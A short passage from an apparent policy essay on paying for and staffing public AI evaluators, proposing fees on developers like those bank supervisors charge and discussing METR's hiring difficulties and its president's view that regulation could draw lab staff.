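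Fees on developers would give public evaluators a steady income. Bank supervisors in the United States and Europe already charge the banks they oversee. A fee of 0.1% of Anthropic's $35 billion revenue would raise $35 million a year, more than three times the $10 million at CAISI. A government would need to collect the money and choose the evaluators itself, because evaluators have reason to please a company that can hire and dismiss them. But METR's experience suggests that money alone would not bring in enough people quickly. At an agency with a pay ceiling, the fees might pay for computing and junior staff but leave senior posts empty.

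Regulation could attract staff to outside evaluators as well as create work for them. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that more lab employees might be willing to join if there were a clear regulatory system, even without being given shares, and that the field could then grow very quickly. A legal duty to audit would give evaluators more influence than they have when a company can ignore them. Lack of influence was a common complaint among safety staff who left the labs. Painter's forecast is untested, though, and the first audits would be due before most new recruits had learned the job.
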